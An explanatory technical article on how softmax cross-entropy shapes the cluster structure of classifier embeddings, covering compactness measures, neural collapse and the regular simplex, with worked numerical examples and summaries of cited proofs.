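# Why cross-entropy training leaves classes spread out and loosely separated in neural classifiers

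## What is the cluster structure of a classifier, and how is it measured?

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of K classes. Most of its layers turn the input into a vector of d numbers, called the embedding. A final linear layer turns the embedding into one score per class. Embeddings of the same class tend to lie near one another, forming a cluster for each class. Cluster structure means how tightly each cluster holds together and how far apart the clusters lie.

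Engineers usually train classifiers by minimising softmax cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives the right class a higher probability. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) describes it as still the standard choice, but notes that it does not explicitly enforce compact classes or wide gaps between them. It is hard to tell how much this matters, partly because researchers measure compactness in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

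### From an input to a loss

For each class k, the last layer holds a vector of weights w_k, called the class vector, and usually a bias b_k. The logit of class k is its score, w_k · h + b_k, where h is the embedding. Softmax turns the K logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Training adjusts the last layer and all the layers before it to lower the average loss over the training set.

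Suppose h = (2, 1), and three classes have the class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with no biases. The logits are 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to about 10.24, so the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The loss is 0.33 if the first class is correct and 1.33 if the second is correct.

The network predicts the class with the highest logit, so it classifies an example correctly when the true class's logit exceeds the other K − 1. Nothing else about the embedding affects accuracy. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) build their argument on this point in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*. Accuracy is measured by checking each example separately, whereas compactness and separation are properties of the whole dataset, and high accuracy does not guarantee them.

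### Four points in a plane

A small example shows the gap. Class A has two examples with embeddings (4, 1) and (4, −1), and class B has two with embeddings (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The class vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), again without biases. Both class vectors have a zero second coordinate, so only the first coordinate of each embedding affects the logits. The classifier gives every example a probability of 99.97% for its own class.

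If the second coordinates change from ±1 to ±3, each cloud becomes three times as tall, but every logit, probability and loss stays the same.

If the second coordinates move again, to ±5, the classifier is still perfect, but the point (4, 5) is now 10 units from the other member of class A and only 8 units from (−4, 5), which belongs to class B. Classifying (4, 5) by its nearest embedding, without the last layer, gives the wrong class.

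### Who relies on the clusters

Many systems discard the last layer. Image retrieval is the clearest example. *Variance & Greediness* (2026) describes embeddings in which items with similar meanings lie close together, so searching means finding the query's nearest neighbours.

Face recognition works the same way, since a deployed system has to compare people who were not among its training classes. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the two standard tasks. Identification ranks a gallery of stored faces by their cosine similarity to the query face. Verification accepts two images as the same person if their similarity passes a threshold. For a single threshold to work, pairs from the same person must score above it and pairs from different people below it, which is why *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) gives small variation within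 a person and large separation between people as the main motive for modifying the softmax loss. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face benchmark, tests a network trained with ArcFace, a loss designed for wide separation. Scores for same-person and different-person pairs separate almost perfectly on sharp frontal photographs, but they overlap heavily on low-resolution, half-hidden or profile faces, so no single threshold separates them.

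A third use is rejecting inputs that belong to no known class. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) identifies drones from their radio signals. The method measures how far a new embedding lies from each class mean, in units of that class's own spread, and rejects the signal if the distance exceeds the class's average by more than three standard deviations. *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (2025), on recognising individual animals, treats an image as a new animal if its distance from the nearest stored image exceeds a single global cut-off. Loose classes make both rules less useful. In the four-point example, a circle around the mean of class A needs a radius of 1 to cover the class in the first version and 3 in the second. An unknown input at (4, 2) falls outside the first circle and inside the second.

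### Covariance measures

The class mean μ_k is the average embedding of class k, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means, with all classes assumed equal in size. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples, where μ_k is the mean of the example's own class. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ over all classes. The diagonal of each matrix holds the variance along each coordinate, and the trace (tr), which is the sum of the diagonal, is the total variance. The total covariance Σ_T of all embeddings around the global mean is Σ_W + Σ_B.

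For the four points, the class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the global mean is the origin. The within-class variance is 1, all along the second coordinate, and the between-class variance is 16, all along the first. If the second coordinates change to ±3, the within-class variance rises to 9 and the between-class variance stays at 16.

The simplest summary is the trace ratio, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which rises from 1/16 to 9/16. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) favours it for theoretical work because it reaches zero only when Σ_W is zero, meaning every embedding equals its class mean. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) also uses it as its main measure.

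More common in the literature is a ratio from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*:

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K

Here Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. Σ_B has no ordinary inverse when d ≥ K, because K class means differ along at most K − 1 directions. Papyan and colleagues interpret the quantity as noise over signal, because it divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, direction by direction. Kothapalli's (2022) review of the field, *Neural Collapse*, gives the same formula.

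For the four points, this ratio is 0 both before and after the stretch, because all the within-class variance lies along the second coordinate, where the class means do not differ and the pseudo-inverse is therefore zero. So a value near zero shows that the classes are tight along the directions in which their means differ, but not how far they spread along other directions. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained an image network in which spread along the directions separating the class means shrank while spread along the others grew.

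Xu and Liu raise two more objections to the usual ratio. The first is numerical. In their network, trained on 1,000 classes, the 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B was about 0.002, so the pseudo-inverse multiplies any variance along that direction by about 500. The result also depends on the cut-off the user chooses for treating an eigenvalue as zero. The second objection is that the ratio changes under transformations that a linear layer can undo. For example, adding the second coordinate of each of the original four points to its first gives (5, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−5, −1). New class vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) recover exactly the old logits, but the ratio rises from 0 to 1/32.

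They propose the Variability Collapse Index (VCI) as a replacement, equal to 1 − tr(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B). No invertible linear transformation changes it, and a value of 0 means complete collapse. It suits their purpose of predicting how well a new linear layer will perform on top of the embeddings. Like the usual ratio, it doesn't measure distance, so all the versions of the four points so far score 0.

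### Cosines

The cosine of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Average within-class cosine is the mean over all pairs with the same label, and average between-class cosine is the mean over all pairs with different labels. Li and colleagues rescale both to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better. They prefer these measures to raw distances, which they consider unfair for comparing models whose embeddings have no fixed scale.

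In the four-point example, stretching the clouds lowers the average within-class cosine from 0.94 to 0.64, counting each point's pair with itself as their formula does, and raises the between-class average from −0.94 to −0.64. By this measure the classes have moved closer together, although neither class mean has moved. Angles depend on both spread and separation, which the covariance matrices measure separately.

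Cosines also depend on where the origin lies. Adding 100 to the second coordinate of all four points makes every cosine exceed 0.99, even between opposite classes, but leaves every distance and logit unchanged. Xu and Liu describe a partial remedy, an index called class separation. It is one minus the ratio of the average within-class cosine distance to the average cosine distance over all pairs, where cosine distance is one minus the cosine.

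### Effective rank

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced this measure for signal processing. It estimates how many directions a matrix effectively uses. For a covariance matrix, it equals e raised to the entropy −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the proportion of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. Two equal variances give 2, proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, and a single direction gives 1.

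*Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines one version of effective rank for the spread inside classes and another for the class means. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) use both to judge trained classifiers in *Neural Collapse by Design*, and list 0 as the ideal for the within-class version. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a nonzero matrix is at least 1, so no class with any spread can reach 0. They also proved that multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant does not change its effective rank, so a class can shrink to a thousandth of its size and keep the same score. A long, thin class with variance 9 along one direction scores 1, while a tiny round class with variance 0.0001 along each of two directions scores 2, so the looser class gets the lower score. Because effective rank counts directions and does not measure size, it cannot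 show by itself that a class is compact.

The between-class version is more informative. It reaches its maximum, K − 1, only when the class means vary equally along K − 1 directions. The means must then be evenly arranged, but the distances between them can still be small or large.

The table compares three layouts of the four points. In the third, the classes spread along the first coordinate instead of the second, with class A at (5, 0) and (3, 0) and class B at (−5, 0) and (−3, 0).

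| Measure | Second coordinates ±1 | Second coordinates ±3 | Spread along the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ratio | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Usual ratio, tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| VCI | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Average within-class cosine | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average between-class cosine | −0.94 | −0.64 | −1 |
| Within-class effective rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third layout is the loosest of the three by the usual ratio but the tightest by cosine, so saying that one loss gives "more compact" classes than another means little without naming the measure.

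### The regular simplex and neural collapse

Class separation is usually judged against an optimal arrangement, the regular simplex, in which K vectors have equal length and every pair forms the same angle, with cosine −1/(K − 1). Papers often call it a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF. Two classes point in opposite directions, three are spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

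*Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (2022) builds the figure one class at a time. The construction starts with two classes at +1 and −1 on a line. To add a third, it adds a dimension and places the new class along it, at (1, 0). It then tilts the first two classes away from the third, to (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), so that all three pairs have cosine −1/2.

Classes cannot be evenly spaced any farther apart than in a regular simplex, and *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse* (2023) gives a short proof. The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors equals K plus the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1), and so is the largest. *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (2022) adds that the regular simplex is the only arrangement that attains this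 bound, provided K is at most d + 1, where d is the embedding dimension. Embeddings with 512 dimensions, the size in *UFPR-PEs*, can therefore hold at most 513 evenly spaced classes, far fewer than the number of people in a large face collection. The angle between classes in the simplex also shrinks quickly toward 90 degrees as the number of classes grows, from 96.4 degrees for ten classes to 90.06 for a thousand.

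Neural collapse combines this spacing with perfect compactness. Papyan and colleagues coined the term for a state that classifiers approach when training continues after the network already labels every training example correctly. They define it by four properties:

1. Within-class variation vanishes: Σ_W goes to zero, so each embedding coincides with its class mean.
2. The class means, after subtraction of the global mean, form a regular simplex.
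3. The class vectors line up with those centred means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's prediction agrees with the nearest-class-mean rule, which picks the class whose mean lies closest to the embedding.

The labels NC1 to NC4 refer to this list, but Koromilas and colleagues use NC4 for a different condition, that all the biases are equal. Some authors use a weaker form of the first property. *MahaVar* (2026), for instance, lets each class fill a small ball around its mean, on the grounds that training rarely achieves the exact state.

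The four points meet three of the conditions exactly. The class means are opposite each other, the class vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) line up with the means, and the nearest-mean rule agrees with the classifier on every example. Only the first condition fails, because the within-class variance is 1 in one version and 9 in the other, yet the usual ratio for that condition is zero in both.

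## What does softmax cross-entropy ask of the embeddings?

Softmax cross-entropy is low when the correct class has a much higher logit than the other classes. Embeddings affect the loss only through the differences between logits, and very different arrangements of embeddings can produce the same differences. A low loss therefore leaves much of the cluster structure undetermined, including how far apart embeddings of the same class are.

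### Only differences between logits count

Take an example of class c with embedding h, and leave out the biases for now. Dividing the top and bottom of its softmax probability by the correct class's exponential, then taking minus the logarithm, gives

L = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(−(w_c − w_j) · h))

*The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) bases its account of the geometry on this form. Each wrong class j contributes one term, which shrinks as the correct class's lead over it, (w_c − w_j) · h, grows. In the earlier example with h = (2, 1) and class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the first class leads the second by 1 and the third by 4. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), which is 0.33 as before. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the leads or the loss.

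The formula for one example's loss contains one embedding and K class vectors. The training loss averages these terms, so it never compares two embeddings or uses a class mean. Das and Chaudhuri (2019), in *On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, contrast it with two older methods that target separation. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis finds directions that separate the class means widely relative to the variance within classes. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between two classes. Cross-entropy comes from maximum likelihood, and any effect it has on separation is indirect.

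The loss also has no minimum at finite logits. Every exponential is positive, so the loss stays above zero for any finite logits and approaches zero only as all the leads grow without limit.

### Pull and push

The direction in which a small move of the embedding lowers the loss fastest is the negative gradient:

−∂L/∂h = w_c − Σ_j p_j w_j = (1 − p_c) w_c − Σ_{j≠c} p_j w_j

Here p_j is the probability that the network currently gives to class j. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the term in w_c as a pull toward the class vector of the correct class and the remaining terms as a push away from the others. For h = (2, 1) with the first class correct, the probabilities 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 give a gradient step of (0.29, −0.27). Taking the whole step moves the embedding to (2.29, 0.73) and lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0.20. Most of the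 push comes from the second class, because it has most of the misplaced probability. A wrong class with almost no probability exerts almost no push, however close its embeddings are. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) relates this weighting to mixture models, in which clusters compete for a share of each data point.

The gradient step adds a multiple of w_c to an embedding, wherever the embedding is, and doesn't pull it toward a particular point. Two embeddings with the same logits get the same step, so the distance between them doesn't change. In the four-point example, both members of class A, (4, 1) and (4, −1), get the step (0.00067, 0), so they move right and stay 2 units apart. Embeddings at (4, 5) and (4, −5) would get the same step and stay 10 units apart.

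Training also moves the class vectors, and Yang and colleagues show that their gradient mirrors the one for embeddings. The embeddings of class k pull w_k toward themselves, each in proportion to how far its predicted probability for class k falls short of 1, and the embeddings of other classes push w_k away. A rare class has few examples pulling its vector and many pushing it, so the class vectors of two rare classes can drift in nearly the same direction.

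Members of a class can influence each other through their shared class vector. Yang and colleagues argue that the pulls align a class's embeddings with its class vector, in line with neural collapse. In the example with four points, this holds for angles but not for distances. The vertical parts of each class's two embeddings cancel in the gradient, so the class vectors stay horizontal. If gradient descent moves only these embeddings and class vectors, and only the loss acts on them, the first coordinates keep growing and the angle within each class shrinks toward zero, but the vertical gap remains exactly 2. A penalty or limit on length changes this outcome. The network can also change it, because its earlier layers produce all the embeddings from shared weights, so moving one embedding disturbs others.

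### Direction and length

Any nonzero embedding is a length r times a unit vector s. Without biases, the lead of class c over class j is therefore r (w_c − w_j) · s. Changing r multiplies every lead by the same positive factor, so the predicted class depends only on direction. The embeddings assigned to each class form a cone that starts at the origin and extends to infinity. A class can therefore spread over a wide range of lengths and a range of angles without any errors.

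*Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) shows that the loss of a correctly classified example falls steadily as its embedding gets longer, if the class vectors and the embedding's direction stay fixed. Doubling an embedding from (2, 1) to (4, 2) lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0.13 if the first class is correct. The same change raises the loss from 1.33 to 2.13 if the second class is correct, because it makes a wrong prediction more confident.

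Doubling the class vectors instead has the same effect on the logits, so the loss again falls to 0.13, but the embeddings do not move. The training loss can therefore fall without any change in the clusters.

Probabilities also give a poor picture of spread. With two classes, a logit lead of 10 gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, and a lead of 20 gives 99.9999998%, so examples with very different logits can have almost the same probabilities. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) plots both for an image network trained on three classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The probabilities bunched near the three corners that represent complete certainty, while the logits of each class spread more broadly. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, within-class variability was higher in the logits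 than in the probabilities during the last phase of training.

Beggas notes that biases can stop the class regions from being cones. Suppose class A has class vector (1, 0) and no bias, and class B has class vector (−1, 0) and a bias of 3. The embedding (1, 0) has logits 1 for A and 2 for B, so it is assigned to class B. Doubling it to (2, 0) changes the logits to 2 and 1, so it is assigned to class A. The boundary is still a straight line, but it no longer passes through the origin, so an embedding's length can affect its class.

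### Invisible directions

An embedding can move in some directions without changing the prediction. If a vector n has the same dot product with every class vector, adding n to h shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities don't change. Beggas calls the set of all such vectors the invisible subspace of the last layer. In the four-point example, this subspace is the vertical axis, so the vertical stretch did not change the loss. The gradient also has no component along an invisible direction, so it does nothing to reverse the stretch.

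The differences between K class vectors span at most K − 1 of the embedding's d dimensions, so at least d − K + 1 independent directions are invisible whenever that number is positive. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-50, a common image network with 2,048-dimensional embeddings, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It has at least 1,049 invisible directions, more than half the total. The logits do not change along 1,048 of them, and they all rise equally along one more.

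Zöngür and colleagues also grouped the invisible directions, which don't affect the output, with directions that affect it only slightly, and found that embeddings still vary strongly across the combined set. They argue that training has little effect along these directions, so the network behaves along them much as it did at random initialisation. This can only be approximately true, because training changes the earlier layers, and those layers also produce the variation along invisible directions. Zöngür and colleagues used this variation to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *ViM* (2022) similarly notes that the part of an embedding that the last layer maps to zero doesn't affect classification but carries information that cannot be recovered from the logits.

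The argument weakens when classes outnumber dimensions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, consider ViT-B/16, an image network with 768-dimensional embeddings and the same 1,000 classes. If its last layer has full rank, no direction maps to zero and at most one raises all the logits equally, so almost every movement of the embedding changes the differences between logits.

Even so, a single example constrains the embedding only a little. Shin and Kim point out that the highest softmax probability is one number, so at any given embedding it has one direction of steepest change. Small movements along the other 767 dimensions leave it unchanged to a first approximation. For a correctly classified example, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so the same is true of the loss. Unlike directions that never affect the loss, these directions change from one embedding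 to the next, and a large enough movement along them usually does alter the loss.

### The best direction at a fixed length

Embeddings can spread out in ways that don't change the logits, so we first consider what the loss requires of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss, so Beggas removes this common shift by subtracting the average logit from each, which makes the K logits sum to zero. The centred logits form a vector with its own length and direction.

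Driving the loss to zero does not settle that direction. Beggas gives an example with three classes, whose examples have these logits:

| Correct class | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2t | 0 | −2t |
| 2 | −2t | 2t | 0 |
| 3 | −2t | 0 | 2t |

In each row, the correct class leads one rival by 2t and the other by 4t, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−2t) + e^(−4t)). The loss falls from 0.14 at t = 1 to about 0.00005 at t = 5, and tends to zero as t grows. For every t, the cosines between the rows stay at −1/2 for classes 1 and 2, −1 for classes 1 and 3, and +1/2 for classes 2 and 3. Classes 2 and 3 therefore stay only 60 degrees apart however small the loss becomes, whereas in a regular simplex all three cosines would be −1/2, which puts every pair 120 degrees apart.

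Beggas proves that, for each class, exactly one centred logit vector of a given length minimises the cross-entropy loss. It gives the correct class a positive logit and all the wrong classes the same negative one, in the ratio K − 1 to −1, where K is the number of classes. For three classes, with the first one correct, this vector is a positive multiple of (2, −1, −1).

For a given correct logit, the sum of the wrong classes' exponentials is smallest when the wrong logits are equal, because the exponential function is convex. A larger correct logit also lowers the loss, and the embedding of fixed length that makes it largest also makes the wrong logits equal. The best directions for the K classes form a regular simplex.

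At t = 1, the first row of the table is (2, 0, −2), with length 2.83 and a loss of 0.14. The best vector of the same length is about (2.31, −1.15, −1.15), with a loss of 0.06. But a skewed vector can also reach a low loss by getting longer. At t = 2, the first row is (4, 0, −4), and its loss is 0.02. A regular simplex therefore gives the lowest loss only among logit vectors of equal length, and ordinary cross-entropy does not fix the length. Beggas adds that a fixed limit on the total squared length of the logits, summed over one example per class, is enough to give all the classes equal lengths and the simplex directions.

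Softening the labels also gives the embeddings a finite best length. Suppose the target puts 90% of its weight on the correct label and spreads the other 10% evenly over all ten classes. The target probabilities are then 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by ln 91, or about 4.5. Beggas shows that softening the labels does not change the best direction.

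Gradient descent can favour the symmetric direction even with no limit on length. Ricci and colleagues treat the logits of each training example as free variables that all start at zero, and prove that they align with the simplex directions as the loss falls. Every wrong class starts with the same probability, so the wrong logits receive equal gradients and stay equal throughout training. In a network, however, the wrong logits may start unequal, and shared weights link the logits of different examples.

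Not every last layer can produce the ideal logits, because the K directions span K − 1 dimensions and the embedding needs at least that many. ViT-B/16 has too few, with 768 dimensions for 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has enough, but its surplus dimensions create its invisible directions.

### From logits to embeddings

Beggas's second counterexample shows that ideal logits do not guarantee ideal embeddings, even without invisible directions. The embeddings and class vectors below follow that construction, with one embedding per class, and are scaled to give round numbers.

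| Class | Balanced embedding | Balanced class vector | Distorted embedding | Distorted class vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.73, 1) | (1.73, 1) | (3.46, 0.5) | (0.87, 2) |
| 2 | (−1.73, 1) | (−1.73, 1) | (−3.46, 0.5) | (−0.87, 2) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) | (0, −4) |

The distorted version doubles the first coordinate of each embedding and halves the second, then does the opposite to the class vectors. The two changes cancel in every dot product, so both versions have the same logits and the same loss. The correct logit is 4 and each wrong logit is −2, which gives the lowest loss possible for a logit vector of that length. The balanced embeddings all have length 2 and are 120 degrees apart. In the distorted version, the embeddings of classes 1 and 2 have length 3.5, the embedding of class 3 has length 1, and the angles between them are about 164, 98 and 98 degrees.

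Under certain conditions, this ambiguity is the only one left. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about two models that give identical probabilities for every input. Suppose the embeddings span all d dimensions, and so do the differences between class vectors, which requires more classes than dimensions. Then an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. Such a map preserves whether two embeddings coincide, but it can change distances and angles, as the stretch in the table does.

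The theorem requires identical probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical ones are not enough. Their construction swaps the positions of some class clusters, along with the class vectors, and then lengthens all the class vectors. As their length grows from 3 to 18, the average divergence between the two models' probabilities falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. The embeddings do not change, and the linear similarity between the two models' embeddings stays near 0.001, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Two classifiers can therefore both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still arrange their classes in unrelated ways.

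A similar effect appeared in practice when a network with two-dimensional embeddings was trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity was only 0.55. The two runs' predictions also differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the runs illustrate the swapping of clusters better than they test the theorem. Most classifiers also use far more than two embedding dimensions.

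Similar logits constrain two models' embeddings more tightly than similar probabilities do. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' centred logits are close on average, a linear map approximately relates their embeddings, provided the logits vary in as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. Close probabilities imply close logits only if no class receives a probability below some floor, and even then the guarantee is weak. With a floor of 0.001, the squared logit distance can be up to about 190,000 times the divergence between the models' probabilities.

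The difference appears when one network learns to imitate another. On a synthetic task with seven classes, students that matched a teacher's probabilities and students that matched its logits all reached 99.9% accuracy, but linear similarity to the teacher was 0.58 with probability matching and 0.999 with logit matching. On images of birds, the students that matched probabilities kept almost none of the teacher's ability to distinguish attributes such as crest colour with a linear layer. Those that matched logits kept much more but were less accurate at naming the species.

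Statements about actual distances need stronger assumptions. Das and Chaudhuri multiply the difference between two embeddings of class c by a matrix whose rows are the differences w_j − w_c, and relate the length of the result to the loss. They assume that all examples of a class divide their leftover probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions. If two such examples are equally confident, the product is zero, however far apart the embeddings are. To draw conclusions about distances, Das and Chaudhuri further assume that the entries of the matrix are independent Gaussian random numbers. They then show that a lower loss raises a lower bound on the probability that two embeddings from different classes lie farther apart than two from the same class. They concede that the assumption is not perfectly valid. A random matrix roughly preserves the relative lengths of vectors chosen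 independently of it, but training adjusts the last layer and the embeddings together. In the four-point example, the matrix for class A is the single row (−2, 0), so the product does not depend on the vertical gap.

Distances between embeddings also matter when the network's activity is noisy. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, study slightly noisy networks and overlapping classes. They show that minimising cross-entropy averaged over the whole data distribution maximises the information that the embedding carries about the class. When the noise is weak relative to the signal, the best embedding expands the space near class boundaries, where a small disturbance could change the predicted class, and contracts it elsewhere. Under these conditions, cross-entropy favours some compression within classes, but not necessarily to a point.

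Beggas removes the stretch shown in the table by adding a preference for short vectors. Among all pairs of embeddings and class vectors that produce the same ideal logits, those with the smallest total squared length have each embedding equal to its class vector, and the embeddings form a regular simplex. Half the total squared length is 12 for the balanced version and 25.5 for the distorted one. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a network's weights, pushes in a similar direction, but Beggas does not claim that it produces this balance in a real network. The result assumes the ideal logits from the start and uses one embedding per class, so it shows that classes are evenly spaced but does not address the spread within a class.

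## Which arrangement of classes minimises cross-entropy?

Neural collapse is the exact minimum of softmax cross-entropy when the vectors have limited length, the classes are equally large and the embedding has enough dimensions. This is the strongest argument against the claim that the loss neglects cluster structure. Most of the proofs use the unconstrained features model, which lets each training example's embedding move freely and ignores the network that produces it.

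### Why a limit on length makes classes compact

Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits, so E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Emergence of Tetrahedral Symmetry in the Final and Penultimate Layers*, bound the lengths of the logit vectors. They then explain why each class shrinks to a point.

The argument starts from the fact that the loss on one example is a convex function of its logits. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Replacing each example's logits with the average for its class therefore never raises the average loss. It lowers the loss unless examples in the same class already had the same logits, up to a constant added to all of an example's logits.

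Different embeddings can still produce the same logits, as (4, 1) and (4, −1) do in the example with four points. A preference for short vectors moves both to (4, 0), the unique shortest embedding with those logits.

### A lower bound for normalised softmax

Normalised softmax applies cross-entropy to cosines. All embeddings and class vectors have length 1, there are no biases, and a scale factor γ multiplies each cosine before softmax. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, proved that the regular simplex is optimal for one embedding per class. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, give the bound for any number of examples per class, provided the classes are equal in size:

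average loss ≥ ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−γK/(K − 1)))

The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice. With the scale factor, the earlier formula for the loss on an example of class k becomes

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(γ(w_j − w_k) · h))

The exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least K − 1 times the exponential of the average exponent. The function ln(1 + (K − 1)eᵗ) is also convex in t, which allows the same step for the average over all the examples. The result is

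average loss ≥ ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−γaK/(K − 1)))

where a is the average over classes of w_k · (μ_k − μ_G), with μ_k the class mean and μ_G the global mean. The bound follows if a cannot exceed 1. Lu and Steinerberger show this with eigenvalues, but the variances defined earlier give a shorter route. Since w_k has length 1, each dot product is at most the length of μ_k − μ_G. The average of these lengths is at most the square root of their average square, which is the between-class variance tr(Σ_B). The embeddings have squared length 1, and this total splits into |μ_G|² + tr(Σ_B) + tr(Σ_W). Hence

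a ≤ √tr(Σ_B) = √(1 − |μ_G|² − tr(Σ_W)) ≤ 1

Reaching a = 1 requires zero within-class variance, a global mean at the origin, and class vectors equal to their class means. The first use of Jensen's inequality holds with equality only if all the wrong classes have equal logits, so w_k must have the same cosine with every other class vector. The class vectors sum to zero, which makes that cosine −1/(K − 1). The second use then also holds with equality, because every example has the same loss. The bound is attained only when each class collapses to a single point at a corner of a regular simplex, which is possible in d dimensions only if K is at most d + 1.

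The same inequality gives the increase in loss caused by spread within classes. With ten classes and a scale factor of γ = 10, the minimum loss is 0.00013. Suppose every embedding tilts 30 degrees away from its class vector, along a direction perpendicular to all the class vectors, with half of each class tilting one way and half the other. The two halves of each class are then 60 degrees apart and a quarter of the total variance lies within classes, yet the loss is only 0.0006. At γ = 1, the same tilt raises the loss from 1.38 to 1.49. Only perfectly compact classes reach the exact minimum, but when γ is large, very loose classes can come extremely close to it.

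### Penalties and local minima

Engineers more often penalise long vectors than fix their lengths. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) add to the average cross-entropy the total squared lengths of the class vectors, the embeddings and the biases, weighted by λ_W/2, λ_H/2 and λ_b/2 respectively. They assume K classes of n examples each and embeddings of dimension d ≥ K. At every global minimum, the class vectors form a regular simplex, the biases are all equal, and each embedding is its class vector multiplied by √(λ_W/(nλ_H)).

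In practice, training rarely penalises embeddings directly. Zhu and colleagues justify penalising them by noting that ordinary weight decay limits the weights of every layer, which limits the length of the embeddings if the inputs are bounded.

Training might not find the global minimum, because the loss is not convex in the embeddings and class vectors jointly. Gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but higher than the global minimum. Zhu and colleagues prove that their problem has no such local minima when d > K, because every stationary point other than a global minimum has a direction along which the loss curves downward.

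The earlier proof requires more feature dimensions (d) than classes (K) because it relies on a dimension that the class vectors do not use. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (Gu and Shen, 2024) extended the result to d = K. The gradients of the K logits sum to zero for every example, so at any stationary point the class vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions, which leaves at least one dimension unused even when d = K.

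Yaras and colleagues prove the equivalent result for vectors of length 1, again with d > K and classes of equal size. Their proof also requires γ to be below 2(d − 2)/(1 + r/K), where r is 0 if the number of classes K is even and 1 if it is odd. For ten classes and 512 dimensions, this limit is 1,020, far above any useful setting, and they conjecture that the theorem holds without the limit.

Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes stationary points of this kind, so in the simplified model they do not prevent it from reaching neural collapse. The theorems do not bound how long this takes, and how close real networks get has to be measured.

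### Can a network place its embeddings freely?

A network computes all its embeddings with the same weights, and some networks cannot place them independently. E and Wojtowytsch give an example with three inputs on a line, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to another. A network with one hidden layer and an activation function that levels off for large inputs cannot set its outputs for the three points independently. E and Wojtowytsch show that gradient descent on such networks generally does not bring the logits of a class together.

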